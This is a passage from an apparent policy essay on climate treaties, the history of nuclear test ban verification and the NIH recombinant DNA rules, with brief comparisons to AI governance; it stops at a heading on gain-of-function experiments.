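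These figures are much less certain than the ones for ozone. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimate of the American cost ranged from $91 billion, if countries could trade permits worldwide, to $852 billion with no effective trading. An early Clinton administration study estimated that a family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year, while an industry-funded study put the cost at $2,700 per household. Sunstein calls the industry figures wildly inflated but notes that they received a great deal of publicity.

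Nordhaus and Boyer published their book in 2000, so senators could not have relied on it in 1997. As with ozone, Sunstein claims only that they had a rough sense of the costs and benefits. The unanimous vote supports this claim, because many of the Democrats who took part wanted action on climate.

### Two replies to Sunstein

The journal that reprinted Sunstein's article in 2008 published two responses. Magraw, in *The Worst of Times, or “It Wouldn’t Be Cool”*, rejects the calculation because nobody could predict how likely a collapse of the Gulf Stream was, or put a price on lost cultures and ecosystems. Magraw also argues that it was a mistake to value Kyoto in isolation, because it was meant as a first step. Developing countries had refused limits until rich countries showed they would cut their own emissions, so part of the treaty's value lay in later agreements it might make possible.

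Magraw, a government official for most of the 1990s, does not believe that cost-benefit analysis drove American policy. Other causes included a Congress hostile to regulation and the Bush administration's oil industry ties and dislike of international law. The title comes from President Bush. Three people who were present say he gave roughly that answer when asked why he would not sign.

The best evidence for Magraw's view is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Senate had not approved it, although industry, the military, environmental groups and two presidents all supported it, so a favourable balance of costs and benefits was clearly not enough. But most of the causes on Magraw's list concern Republicans, and they do not explain why no Democrat voted against the 1997 resolution. In 2022 the Senate also approved an environmental treaty, the Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases,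 with more than 20 Republican votes. Sunstein would expect this result, because the industry already had substitutes to sell.

Orszag and Dinan accept that perceived costs and benefits matter, but they doubt Sunstein's proposal to bring China in with a generous allowance of permits that it could sell. They reply that the United States would then receive fewer permits and send money to China, which would make the deal better for China but worse for Americans.

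They also argue that the damage estimates obscure the main reason to act. Nordhaus and Boyer included the risk of catastrophe by converting it into a smaller, certain loss. For example, a 2 per cent chance of losing a quarter of national income has an expected cost of only 0.5 per cent of that income. People pay more than the expected cost to insure against such losses, and Orszag and Dinan suggest that governments might view emission cuts the same way. This is a good reason to think that the estimates understated the benefits of climate policy in general. It is a weaker argument for Kyoto, because a treaty that lowered the temperature by a few hundredths of a degree would have provided little insurance unless it led to larger cuts.

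### How the Paris Agreement works

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country is expected to submit a plan but decides what to put in it, which avoids the Senate's objection. Members share the goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C.

Some duties under the Paris Agreement are legally binding. Each member must submit a plan, renew it every five years, take domestic measures aimed at achieving it, and report its emissions. Developed countries must provide money to developing ones, although the treaty sets no amount. The emission targets inside the plans are not binding, so missing a target does not itself break the treaty. A committee reviews compliance, but the agreement requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

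American negotiators insisted on this structure. In the last hours of the talks, they found that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets. The organizers changed the word to "should" so that President Obama could join without the Senate vote that a binding target would have required.

The Paris Agreement's looser terms attracted far more members. China and India both submitted plans, and the agreement took effect within a year, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven.

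### Did talk replace action?

Agreement on climate did not strictly take the place of action, because binding rules followed. Kyoto's limits were law for its members, and the European Union backed them in 2005 with a market in emission permits, under which companies pay a fine for every tonne they fail to cover. European law now requires a 55 per cent cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030. In December 2025 the EU's legislators agreed on a binding 90 per cent cut by 2040, part of which countries may meet with foreign carbon credits.

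A weaker version of the claim is that Kyoto was itself mostly talk. Sunstein suspected that some governments ratified it as a "kind of 'cheap talk'", to please voters and embarrass the United States without expecting to comply, and he expected most EU countries to miss their targets. In 2003 Spain's emissions were 42 per cent above 1990 levels, against a permitted 15 per cent, and Canada's were up 24 per cent although it was required to cut them. Canada later withdrew, but Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that stayed in for the full first period complied, nine of them with the help of bought credits.

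Compliance with the Kyoto Protocol had a limited effect on the atmosphere. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that its commitments cut countries' domestic emissions by about 7 per cent but did not cut the emissions from producing what those countries consumed, because they imported more carbon-heavy goods.

The United States after 2001 is a better candidate for replacement. After rejecting Kyoto, the Bush administration set a voluntary goal of cutting emissions per dollar of output by 18 per cent in ten years. Total emissions can rise under such a goal, as they did between 1990 and 2004, even though emissions per dollar fell by 21 per cent. But the goal cannot have caused the rejection of Kyoto, which came first. Pressure for a law also continued after the goal was set. A bill to cap emissions won 43 votes in the Senate in 2003, and in 2005 the Senate passed a resolution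 in favour of mandatory limits with 53 votes.

The Paris Agreement also probably did not displace a stronger treaty. By 2015 the US Senate still opposed one, China and India had refused binding cuts for two decades, and Japan, Russia and Canada had declined further targets under Kyoto. Annual conferences may still let leaders look active without giving up much, but nobody has shown that a binding world treaty would have been more likely without them.

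### Why warming projections have fallen

Defenders of the talks often point out that forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen from 4°C or more to below 3°C. How much of that drop is progress depends on which earlier forecast is used for comparison.

The highest warming projection came from a scenario called RCP8.5, which leads to nearly 5°C. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters pointed out in 2020 that it assumed a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Its designers meant it as an extreme case, but many researchers and journalists presented it as what would happen without new policies. Much of the difference between 5°C and today's figures therefore comes from correcting an unlikely assumption about coal, not an error in the physics. Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 older temperature projections and found that 14 were consistent with later measurements after adjusting for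 differences between assumed and actual emissions.

A fairer comparison uses warming forecasts based on the policies in place at the time. According to UNEP's 2025 emissions report, these forecasts were 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement and 2.8°C ten years later. If countries carried out their plans in full, warming would reach 2.3 to 2.5°C. The forecasts fell by about 0.3°C in the last year of that decade, but UNEP attributed 0.1°C of this to revised methods.

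Cheaper clean energy explains part of the real improvement. The IPCC reported that the cost of solar power fell by 85 per cent between 2010 and 2019, and that of wind power by 55 per cent. Policy contributed to this, as Germany, China and others subsidized solar panels long before they were competitive. Goksin Kavlak and colleagues attributed roughly 60 per cent of the fall in panel prices since 1980 to policies that enlarged the market. But these policies were mostly national, and Germany's began before Kyoto took effect.

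Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser estimated in 2020 that national climate legislation had lowered carbon dioxide emissions in 2016 by 5.9 billion tonnes, more than the United States emitted that year. The estimate relies on comparing countries that passed many laws with countries that passed few, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin found that the European permit market had a smaller effect, a reduction of about 3.8 per cent of the EU's emissions between 2008 and 2016.

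Policy has therefore lowered projected warming, probably by a few tenths of a degree by 2100, and much of that came through national laws and subsidies. The treaties' share is harder to isolate, because they gave governments a reason and a deadline to legislate, but some would have acted anyway. World emissions have not yet fallen. Fossil carbon dioxide emissions rose by almost 75 per cent between 1990 and 2024, because renewable energy has mostly met new demand rather than replacing much coal, oil or gas.

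### The record to late 2026

The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, with no penalty for either exit. That month President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 framework convention. Withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, advised unanimously that each country's climate plan under the Paris Agreement must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that its government must make a serious effort to carry the plan out. The judges also found that a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate applies even to countries outside the climate treaties, and that a country in breach may owe compensation. The opinion is not binding, and the court can hear a case against a country only with that country's consent. National courts and future claimants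 can cite the opinion, but it does not make the Paris targets enforceable.

Countries have found it hard to agree even on wording at the yearly conferences. In Brazil in 2025, many delegations wanted a plan for phasing out fossil fuels, but the final decision left it out, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). The 2026 talks in Antalya, Turkey, ran two days late and ended without a main political agreement, which The News International's *COP31 Climate Talks* (2026) described as the first such breakdown since Copenhagen in 2009. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed text because it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. Many developing countries objected to the lack of progress on money, including on a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate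 change.

Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for the collapse and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. They published their account with the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. Those countries also object that the EU's new charge on the carbon in imported goods, such as steel and cement, is unfair. The charge is climate policy's closest equivalent to the trade penalties in the ozone treaty.

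Delegates adopted 36 other decisions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed a pledge that electricity would supply 35 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035.

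## What can be detected can be banned: the partial success on nuclear testing

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion released as much energy as 15 million tonnes of TNT, more than twice what the bomb's designers expected. Radioactive fallout spread over more than 11,000 square kilometres, reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Within weeks the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing.

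Nine years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, under water and in space, but kept the right to test underground. They exempted underground tests mainly because they could not agree on how to check for them, while they could detect the other tests from a distance.

### Fallout and the scientists

Fallout contains strontium-90, which the body treats like calcium, so children who drink contaminated milk store it in their bones and teeth. American researchers collected baby teeth and found that strontium-90 was building up in them. American support for a test ban rose from 20 per cent in 1954 to 63 per cent in 1957. The chemist Linus Pauling then gathered the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists in 43 countries, including 219 in the Soviet Union, for a petition that he sent to the United Nations in 1958.

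Edward Teller, a physicist who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, disagreed, as did Lewis Strauss, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made American bombs. They argued that fallout was fairly harmless at the doses Americans received. Teller also hoped that more tests would lead to "clean" bombs without fallout. The Soviet weapons designer Andrei Sakharov replied that even a clean bomb turns nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. He estimated that each megaton would kill 6,600 people over 8,000 years, assuming that tiny doses do harm and that the world's population would reach 30 billion.

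The argument that the Soviet Union would test in secret carried more weight in Washington. Strauss pressed it on President Eisenhower, who shared the fear. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Eisenhower set up a science advisory committee of his own, and its members thought monitoring could work. He proposed that scientists from both sides settle the technical question before diplomats discussed a ban. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that experts could not solve a political problem, but agreed in May 1958.

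### What the instruments could detect

Experts from eight countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, by the CIA official Herbert Scoville, describes the methods they considered for detecting nuclear tests. The experts measured explosions in kilotons, each equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

A nuclear explosion in the air produces a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive debris that travel a long way. With enough listening posts, microphones could pick up the pressure wave of a one-kiloton explosion. Meteors and volcanoes make similar waves, and lightning makes similar radio signals, but no natural event produces fresh fission debris. Posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could collect that debris within 5 to 20 days, and aircraft could collect it sooner.

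When a bomb explodes deep underground, rock traps the debris and blocks the other signals, leaving only seismic waves, the vibrations that earthquakes also cause. The experts' best way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground at every station first moves away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground first moves away from the source at some stations and towards it at others. To rule out an explosion, analysts needed clear signals from at least five well-placed stations. When the event was small or far away, background vibration could hide the first movement.

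The number of posts therefore depended on the smallest underground explosion that governments wanted to identify. The Western delegation calculated that identifying one-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts, while the Soviets proposed 100. They settled on a system for five-kiloton explosions, with 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Between 15 and 20 of the posts would be on Soviet territory, each with a staff of 30 or more.

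Even this system would leave 20 to 100 events a year that might be explosions of five kilotons or more. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, published that year, calculated that one side or the other would have grounds to suspect cheating two to eight times a month. The experts agreed that inspectors should visit the sites of these events. The inspectors would look for fresh tunnels and mine shafts, and might have to drill hundreds of feet to find radioactive material.

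Scoville considered Soviet acceptance of inspection perhaps the most important concession of the conference. He concluded that Moscow did not intend to cheat and would openly abandon a ban rather than risk being caught cheating. The experts announced that a workable control system was technically feasible. They left the diplomats to decide who would staff the control posts and who could order an inspection.

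### The same experts, a year later

The seismic estimates came from a single American underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton test called Rainier in September 1957. In October 1958 the United States set off several more. Their signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as scientists had expected, and the first movement was harder to see. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, from that December, government seismologists concluded that the experts' statements about five-kiloton explosions were closer to the truth for 20-kiloton ones.

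Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When scientists from both sides finally met in late 1959, they could not agree on how to read it. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, traces part of the dispute to two formulas for the seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion of *Y* kilotons:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

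| Yield | American magnitude | Soviet magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 |

The formulas nearly agree for large explosions and differ most for small ones, which were the hardest to monitor. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so a small difference in magnitude greatly changes the number of false alarms. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The Soviets, who left out readings they considered unreliable, estimated 3,000.

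The Americans also presented a theory called decoupling. If a country set off a bomb in a large underground cavity, the air in the cavity would cushion the blast and could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton explosion would look like a 1-kiloton one. Soviet scientists dismissed the theory, and one of them suggested that a cavity might strengthen the signal.

Every scientist took the same side as his government. The American physicist Hans Bethe wanted a test ban, but he and a colleague who opposed one both defended the decoupling theory. Barth found no sign that the Soviet scientists were insincere in their arguments, or that Washington had told its delegation to emphasize disagreement. The data were sparse enough to allow both readings, and each side chose the one that suited its policy. The Soviet scientists wanted to save the 1958 report as the basis for a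 quick ban, while the Americans did not trust Moscow and wanted a system that would catch any cheating.

### A halt without a treaty

On 31 October 1958, the three nuclear powers opened talks on a test ban, and they stopped testing at about the same time. They had hurried to finish their programmes in the two months before, conducting at least 54 American tests and 14 Soviet ones. The moratorium had no inspectors and no penalties, yet it lasted almost three years.

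The testing moratorium weakened well before it ended. In December 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer considered itself bound by it, although the country did not resume testing. France, which had never promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit collapsed where leaders had hoped to agree on a test ban.

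At the end of August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. In October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest ever. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks of the announcement and atmospheric tests the following April. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group.

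Scoville had been right that the Soviet Union would break a halt to testing openly. But a panel under Bethe concluded that Soviet laboratories had prepared for new tests throughout the moratorium, while American ones had been fairly inactive. Bethe, who had supported a ban, said in January 1962 that it was no longer desirable. The episode made it harder to argue in Washington for any agreement based on trust.

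### Seven inspections or three

The negotiators' argument about detection gradually narrowed to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. In 1960 the United States asked for about 20, based on how often suspicious earthquakes occurred. The Soviet Union wanted to set the number politically and would accept three. Khrushchev told President Kennedy in 1961 that anything more would be spying. The Soviets later withdrew that offer, but in December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote that he would again accept a few inspections. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven, and Kennedy was privately willing to accept six. In April Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three.

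A simple calculation shows the difference between seven inspections a year and three. Suppose that instruments left 70 unexplained events a year in the Soviet Union, and that ten were secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits would have a 68 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and three visits a 37 per cent chance. Intelligence could improve those odds, but the inspectors would still have to find evidence at the site. If a country held only one secret test, the chance of a visit to its site would be 10 per cent with seven inspections and about 4 per cent with three.

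The extra visits would have helped, but even seven could not have guaranteed that inspectors would catch cheating. Both leaders also faced political pressure over the number. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members distrusted any deal with Moscow. Khrushchev thought he had already made a large concession, and other Soviet officials opposed any inspections. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, later blamed the failure to reach a ban in 1960 on the American obsession with a "big hole" and the excessive number of inspections the Americans wanted because of it.

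### The treaty of 1963

A ban that allowed underground tests needed no inspectors. The AEC recommended such a ban in December 1958, on the principle that a treaty should prohibit only tests that were "detectable and identifiable". Eisenhower proposed it in April 1959, and Khrushchev called it a "dishonest deal". The Soviet Union had good reason to object, because by the end of 1962 it had carried out only two underground tests, against 89 by the United States.

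The missile crisis made both leaders more eager for an agreement, and Soviet nuclear scientists urged Khrushchev to consider the harm from fallout. On 2 July 1963 he himself proposed a partial ban. Negotiators in Moscow finished the text within ten days of starting work.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allows underground explosions if no radioactive debris crosses the testing country's borders. Each member monitors the others with its own instruments and may withdraw if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. More than 100 countries had signed within six months after it took effect, but France and China refused. China's government called it a fraud that protected the monopoly of countries that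 had already done enough atmospheric tests.

### A gain for health, and a smaller protest

The two superpowers moved their tests underground and together carried out more of them. In the table, "above ground" includes tests under water and in space, and the figures for the earlier decade are approximate.

| | 1953–62, above ground | 1953–62, underground | 1963–72, above ground | 1963–72, underground |
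|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 179 | 89 | 0 | 385 |
| Soviet Union | 216 | 2 | 0 | 157 |
| Total | 395 | 91 | 0 | 542 |

Health benefited as the amount of radioactive material in the atmosphere fell steeply after 1963. At its peak that year, fallout gave the average person a dose equal to about 5 per cent of natural background radiation. The harm to any individual was therefore usually small, but fallout affected almost everyone on Earth.

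The treaty may not deserve all the credit. Arthur Dean, one of Kennedy's negotiators, thought public opposition would have forced the United States to stop atmospheric tests within four years anyway. But France continued them until 1974 and China until 1980. Both had newer programmes and more to learn, so they are an imperfect guide to what the superpowers would have done. They still show that public disapproval could take a long time to stop a government that had accepted no limit.

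Critics say the treaty also took away the pressure for a full ban. The encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the public pushed less for one once the most visible sign of the arms race had disappeared. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, argues that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

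Eisenhower's science advisers wrote in a 1958 State Department memorandum that an atmospheric ban would address worldwide concern about fallout but probably have "little effect on weapon development". The partial ban of 1963 still allowed underground tests. The heads of the armed services made an aggressive programme of these tests a condition of their support for the ban, and Kennedy promised one.

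The treaty may not have prevented a full ban in 1963, because Khrushchev had already withdrawn his offer of inspections in April, three months before the Moscow talks. Protest also continued after the treaty, and Greenpeace began in 1971 as a campaign against an underground test in Alaska. In the late 1970s the treaty's three original members agreed on much of a complete ban, including inspections in principle, but were still arguing over the details of verification when President Carter left office.

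The 1963 treaty probably delayed a full ban by easing public pressure, since governments no longer criticized for fallout could let talks drift. But governments had disputed verification before the treaty and kept disputing it afterward, so the delay it caused was probably much shorter than the 33 years that passed before they agreed on a full ban. The treaty was still action rather than a substitute for it, because it was a binding rule and dealt with the harm that had first alarmed the public.

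### The full ban that never took effect

The disputes of 1959 led the US Defense Department to increase its seismology funding more than thirtyfold, according to Barth. By the 1990s seismologists could identify much smaller explosions, and the Cold War had ended. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. Negotiations on a full ban began in January 1994. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that the talks were strained when France and China announced that they needed more tests first. Both finished testing in 1996.

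The negotiating conference in Geneva worked by consensus, so India was able to block the text. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. President Clinton signed it with the pen Kennedy had used for the 1963 treaty, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

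The treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. Its planned monitoring network has 321 stations. Of these, 170 are seismic, about the number of posts the experts proposed in 1958. The others detect sound waves in the oceans and the air or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six North Korean tests, including the first, in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton.

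Nuclear tests can be monitored from far away because an explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres from the site. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists the difficulty of detecting AI as one of the ways it differs from nuclear technology.

Any member may request an inspection of a suspicious event, and it goes ahead if 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's executive council agree, so no single government has the veto that Moscow once demanded. But inspections can begin only once the treaty takes effect, which requires ratification by all 44 named countries with nuclear reactors or research programmes. Of the nine that have not ratified it, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not. This rule ensures that no nuclear power is bound while its rivals are free, but it also lets any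 one of the 44 keep the treaty out of force, a power no small producer had under the Montreal Protocol.

The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval required 67. Opponents argued that very small tests could still escape detection, and that scientists had not yet shown they could keep old warheads reliable without test explosions. Republican leaders had scheduled the vote at short notice, and most of their party voted against the treaty.

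### Restraint without a treaty in force

Since 1998, when India and Pakistan each carried out a short series of nuclear tests, only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon, most recently in 2017. Countries had carried out about 2,000 tests in the half-century before 1998. On the ladder of commitment, the major powers' restraint is a moratorium, because the treaty is not in force. It has lasted more than three decades for the United States, Russia and Britain, compared with less than three years for the moratorium of 1958.

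Self-interest explains much of the difference. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and uses the data in computer simulations. In *Experts* (Losey, 2025), experts said that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. As the most experienced nuclear power, it loses little by stopping and keeps its rivals behind. In 1961, by contrast, both superpowers were still developing new types of warhead and missile.

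Fear of exposure also discourages testing, because a government can no longer expect to hide a militarily useful test of normal size. Countries that did test have also faced sanctions, which the United States imposed on India and Pakistan in 1998 and the UN Security Council imposed repeatedly on North Korea. The treaty's contribution is harder to measure. Three of the powers had stopped testing before the negotiations began, but the approaching signature gave France and China a deadline, and both stopped in the year the treaty opened for signing.

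### Since 2023

In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though it remains a signatory. President Putin said this put Russia in the same position as the United States, and officials promised not to test unless the Americans did.

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what this meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and some people took the order to refer to missiles. Days later the energy secretary said that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests.

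Early in 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. It has also accused Russia of such tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), nobody has independently confirmed the charges, and the seismic data from Lop Nur are inconclusive. An inspection might settle the question, but inspections under the treaty cannot begin until it takes effect. As of October 2026 the United States had not resumed explosive testing.

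American scientists are working on a problem their predecessors raised in 1959, that setting off a nuclear test in a cavity can weaken its signal. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that they set off ordinary explosives in a tunnel to learn how to recognize such a test. The Trump administration has also been pressing China to agree to reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026) in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*.

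## Rules made through research funding: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function experiments

American officials could start limiting risky biology experiments with the researchers who applied to them for funding, whereas limiting nuclear tests requires the consent of rival governments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026), and it can attach a safety rule to any grant.

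A university that accepts the grant agrees to follow the rule and sets up a local committee to review experiments. If its researchers break the rule, NIH can cut off their funding or, in serious cases, the university's. Officials can write or relax such a rule quickly because it doesn't need a vote in Congress or the agreement of other countries.

A funder cannot impose its rules on people who do not need its money. NIH has narrowed this gap since the late 1970s by requiring any university that takes its money for recombinant DNA research to follow its guidelines in all such research, whoever funds it. But a company that takes no federal money does not have to follow them.

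### The halt of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

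In July 1974, Berg's group of eleven published a letter asking colleagues not to give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and not to join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that multiplies in bacteria. David Baltimore, one of the signatories, recalled of some experiments that "we didn't want to see them done at all". The group also asked NIH to write guidelines and called for an international conference early the next year, so scientists knew roughly how long they would have to wait.

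Nobody could punish a scientist for breaking the 1974 halt on some recombinant DNA experiments, just as nobody can punish an AI company today for dropping a voluntary pledge. Yet Berg later said that researchers everywhere observed it. Few laboratories could do the experiments at the time, and the signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed one of the main methods and had a lot to lose from a delay.

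### Matching precautions to hazards

About 150 people, nearly all of them life scientists, met at Asilomar in February 1975. Some of the most prominent, including James Watson, opposed restrictions by then. Lawyers told the meeting that researchers and universities might be liable if someone fell ill. On the last day, only a handful of participants voted against a statement saying that most experiments could resume with suitable precautions but the most dangerous should wait.

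The agreement depended on both sides accepting that precautions should be stricter where the likely hazard was greater. NIH turned this principle into detailed rules in June 1976. The rules combined physical containment, which keeps microbes inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which uses microbes that cannot survive outside it. NIH defined four physical levels, P1 to P4, and three biological levels, EK1 to EK3, the latter for work in a laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12.

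| Source of the inserted DNA | Containment in 1976 | What the physical level meant |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 | Ordinary good practice on an open bench |
| Most plants | P2 and EK1 | Restricted access while work is in progress |
| Mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 | Safety cabinets, with air flowing into the room and not out |
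| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 | P4 adds airlocks, showers and sealed cabinets |

Primate DNA ranked highest because it was the most likely to contain viruses that could infect people. As the last row shows, a laboratory could work with less physical containment if it used a bacterium less able to survive outside the laboratory.

The EK2 standard allowed no more than one bacterium in 100 million to perpetuate the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten might do so after a one-millilitre spill. Physical barriers therefore had to make spills rare. NIH also banned some experiments, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens and the deliberate release of altered organisms.

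These rankings were mostly informed guesses, because nobody had measured the hazards. But a researcher could look up what an experiment required, and NIH could change an entry when better evidence became available.

### The dispute in Cambridge

On the evening NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on them. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in the city. George Wald, a Nobel laureate on Harvard's faculty, opposed the plan, and Vellucci argued that people who would live with the results should have a say. The city council asked for a temporary halt to P3 and P4 work and appointed a board of residents to study the question.

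According to Issues in Science and Technology, the board met twice a week throughout autumn 1976. It heard scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explain their experiments, and it held public debates between supporters and opponents. The board knew that if its members could not agree on rules, the council might ban the work altogether. It recommended allowing the research, with a city biohazards committee and regular inspections that NIH did not require.

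The ordinance of February 1977 applied to anyone working in the city, including the private companies that the NIH guidelines did not cover. Towns including Ann Arbor, Princeton and Berkeley held similar reviews. The article credits the Cambridge process with building the trust that let the city become a centre of the biotechnology industry. That is plausible, since companies knew the rules, but Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted them anyway.

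### Why Congress passed no law

In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a national commission with power to license laboratories, including private ones. Representative Paul Rogers wanted to leave more control with the health department. Many scientists were at first willing to accept a federal law because it might override differing local laws, but they turned against it when they saw how strict it could be.

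Universities and scientific societies lobbied hard, and new evidence helped them. In June 1977 specialists in gut bacteria met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding DNA to the K-12 strain was very unlikely to turn it into an epidemic pathogen. Kennedy stopped backing the Senate bill that autumn. A milder House bill in 1978 would have extended the NIH rules to everyone for a limited time, but the full House never voted on it.

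The guidelines probably weakened the case for a law, since opponents could point out that most researchers were already following safety rules. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* quotes participants who had hoped for this in 1975, fearing "heavy legislation" if they could not agree. Concern about the hazards was also falling, so it is hard to know how much the guidelines contributed. They were still binding on most of the field, so biologists had replaced a stricter rule with a looser one rather than with discussion alone. Britain chose the stricter course and in 1978 legally required all laboratories, including commercial ones, to notify the authorities of recombinant DNA work.

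### How the rules became looser

Researchers could test some of the original fears. At NIH, a team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, in food or by injection. The mice almost never became infected, although the virus alone infects them easily. Meanwhile, laboratories around the world ran many recombinant experiments, and nobody reported an illness caused by the new DNA.

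NIH revised the guidelines at the end of 1978, exempting about a third of experiments and lowering the containment required for many others. By the early 1980s it had exempted most work in *E. coli* K-12. In 1982 its advisory committee considered a proposal from Baltimore and Allan Campbell to make the guidelines voluntary, but decided to keep them compulsory.

They are still in force. In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace them with a policy that would also cover natural pathogens and toxins and apply to all such research at any institution with NIH funding. NIH accepted comments until October and had not issued a final version by mid-November.

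### What Asilomar left out

The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Kennedy complained soon afterwards that scientists had been making public policy in private. Historians such as Sheldon Krimsky and Susan Wright later argued that treating the issue as one of laboratory safety gave biologists control of it, because they were the experts on containment. This left out questions on which biologists have no special authority, such as whether to change human genes at all.

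Berg replied that the participants had only a few days and that safety was the urgent problem. Human gene therapy was still remote, and adding it would probably have prevented any agreement. Governments had already signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972.

The case for leaving ethics and weapons off the Asilomar agenda is stronger for ethics. NIH's advisory committee took up gene therapy in the 1980s and reviewed proposals in public before the first approved trial in 1990, so the delay did little harm. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no means of verification, and the Soviet Union was secretly starting a programme that would use the new techniques to make pathogens more dangerous, though a statement from Asilomar would probably not have stopped it. The narrow agenda does limit what can be concluded from the conference, because the participants settled only a safety question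 on which they already shared most of their aims.

### Which experiments count as gain-of-function

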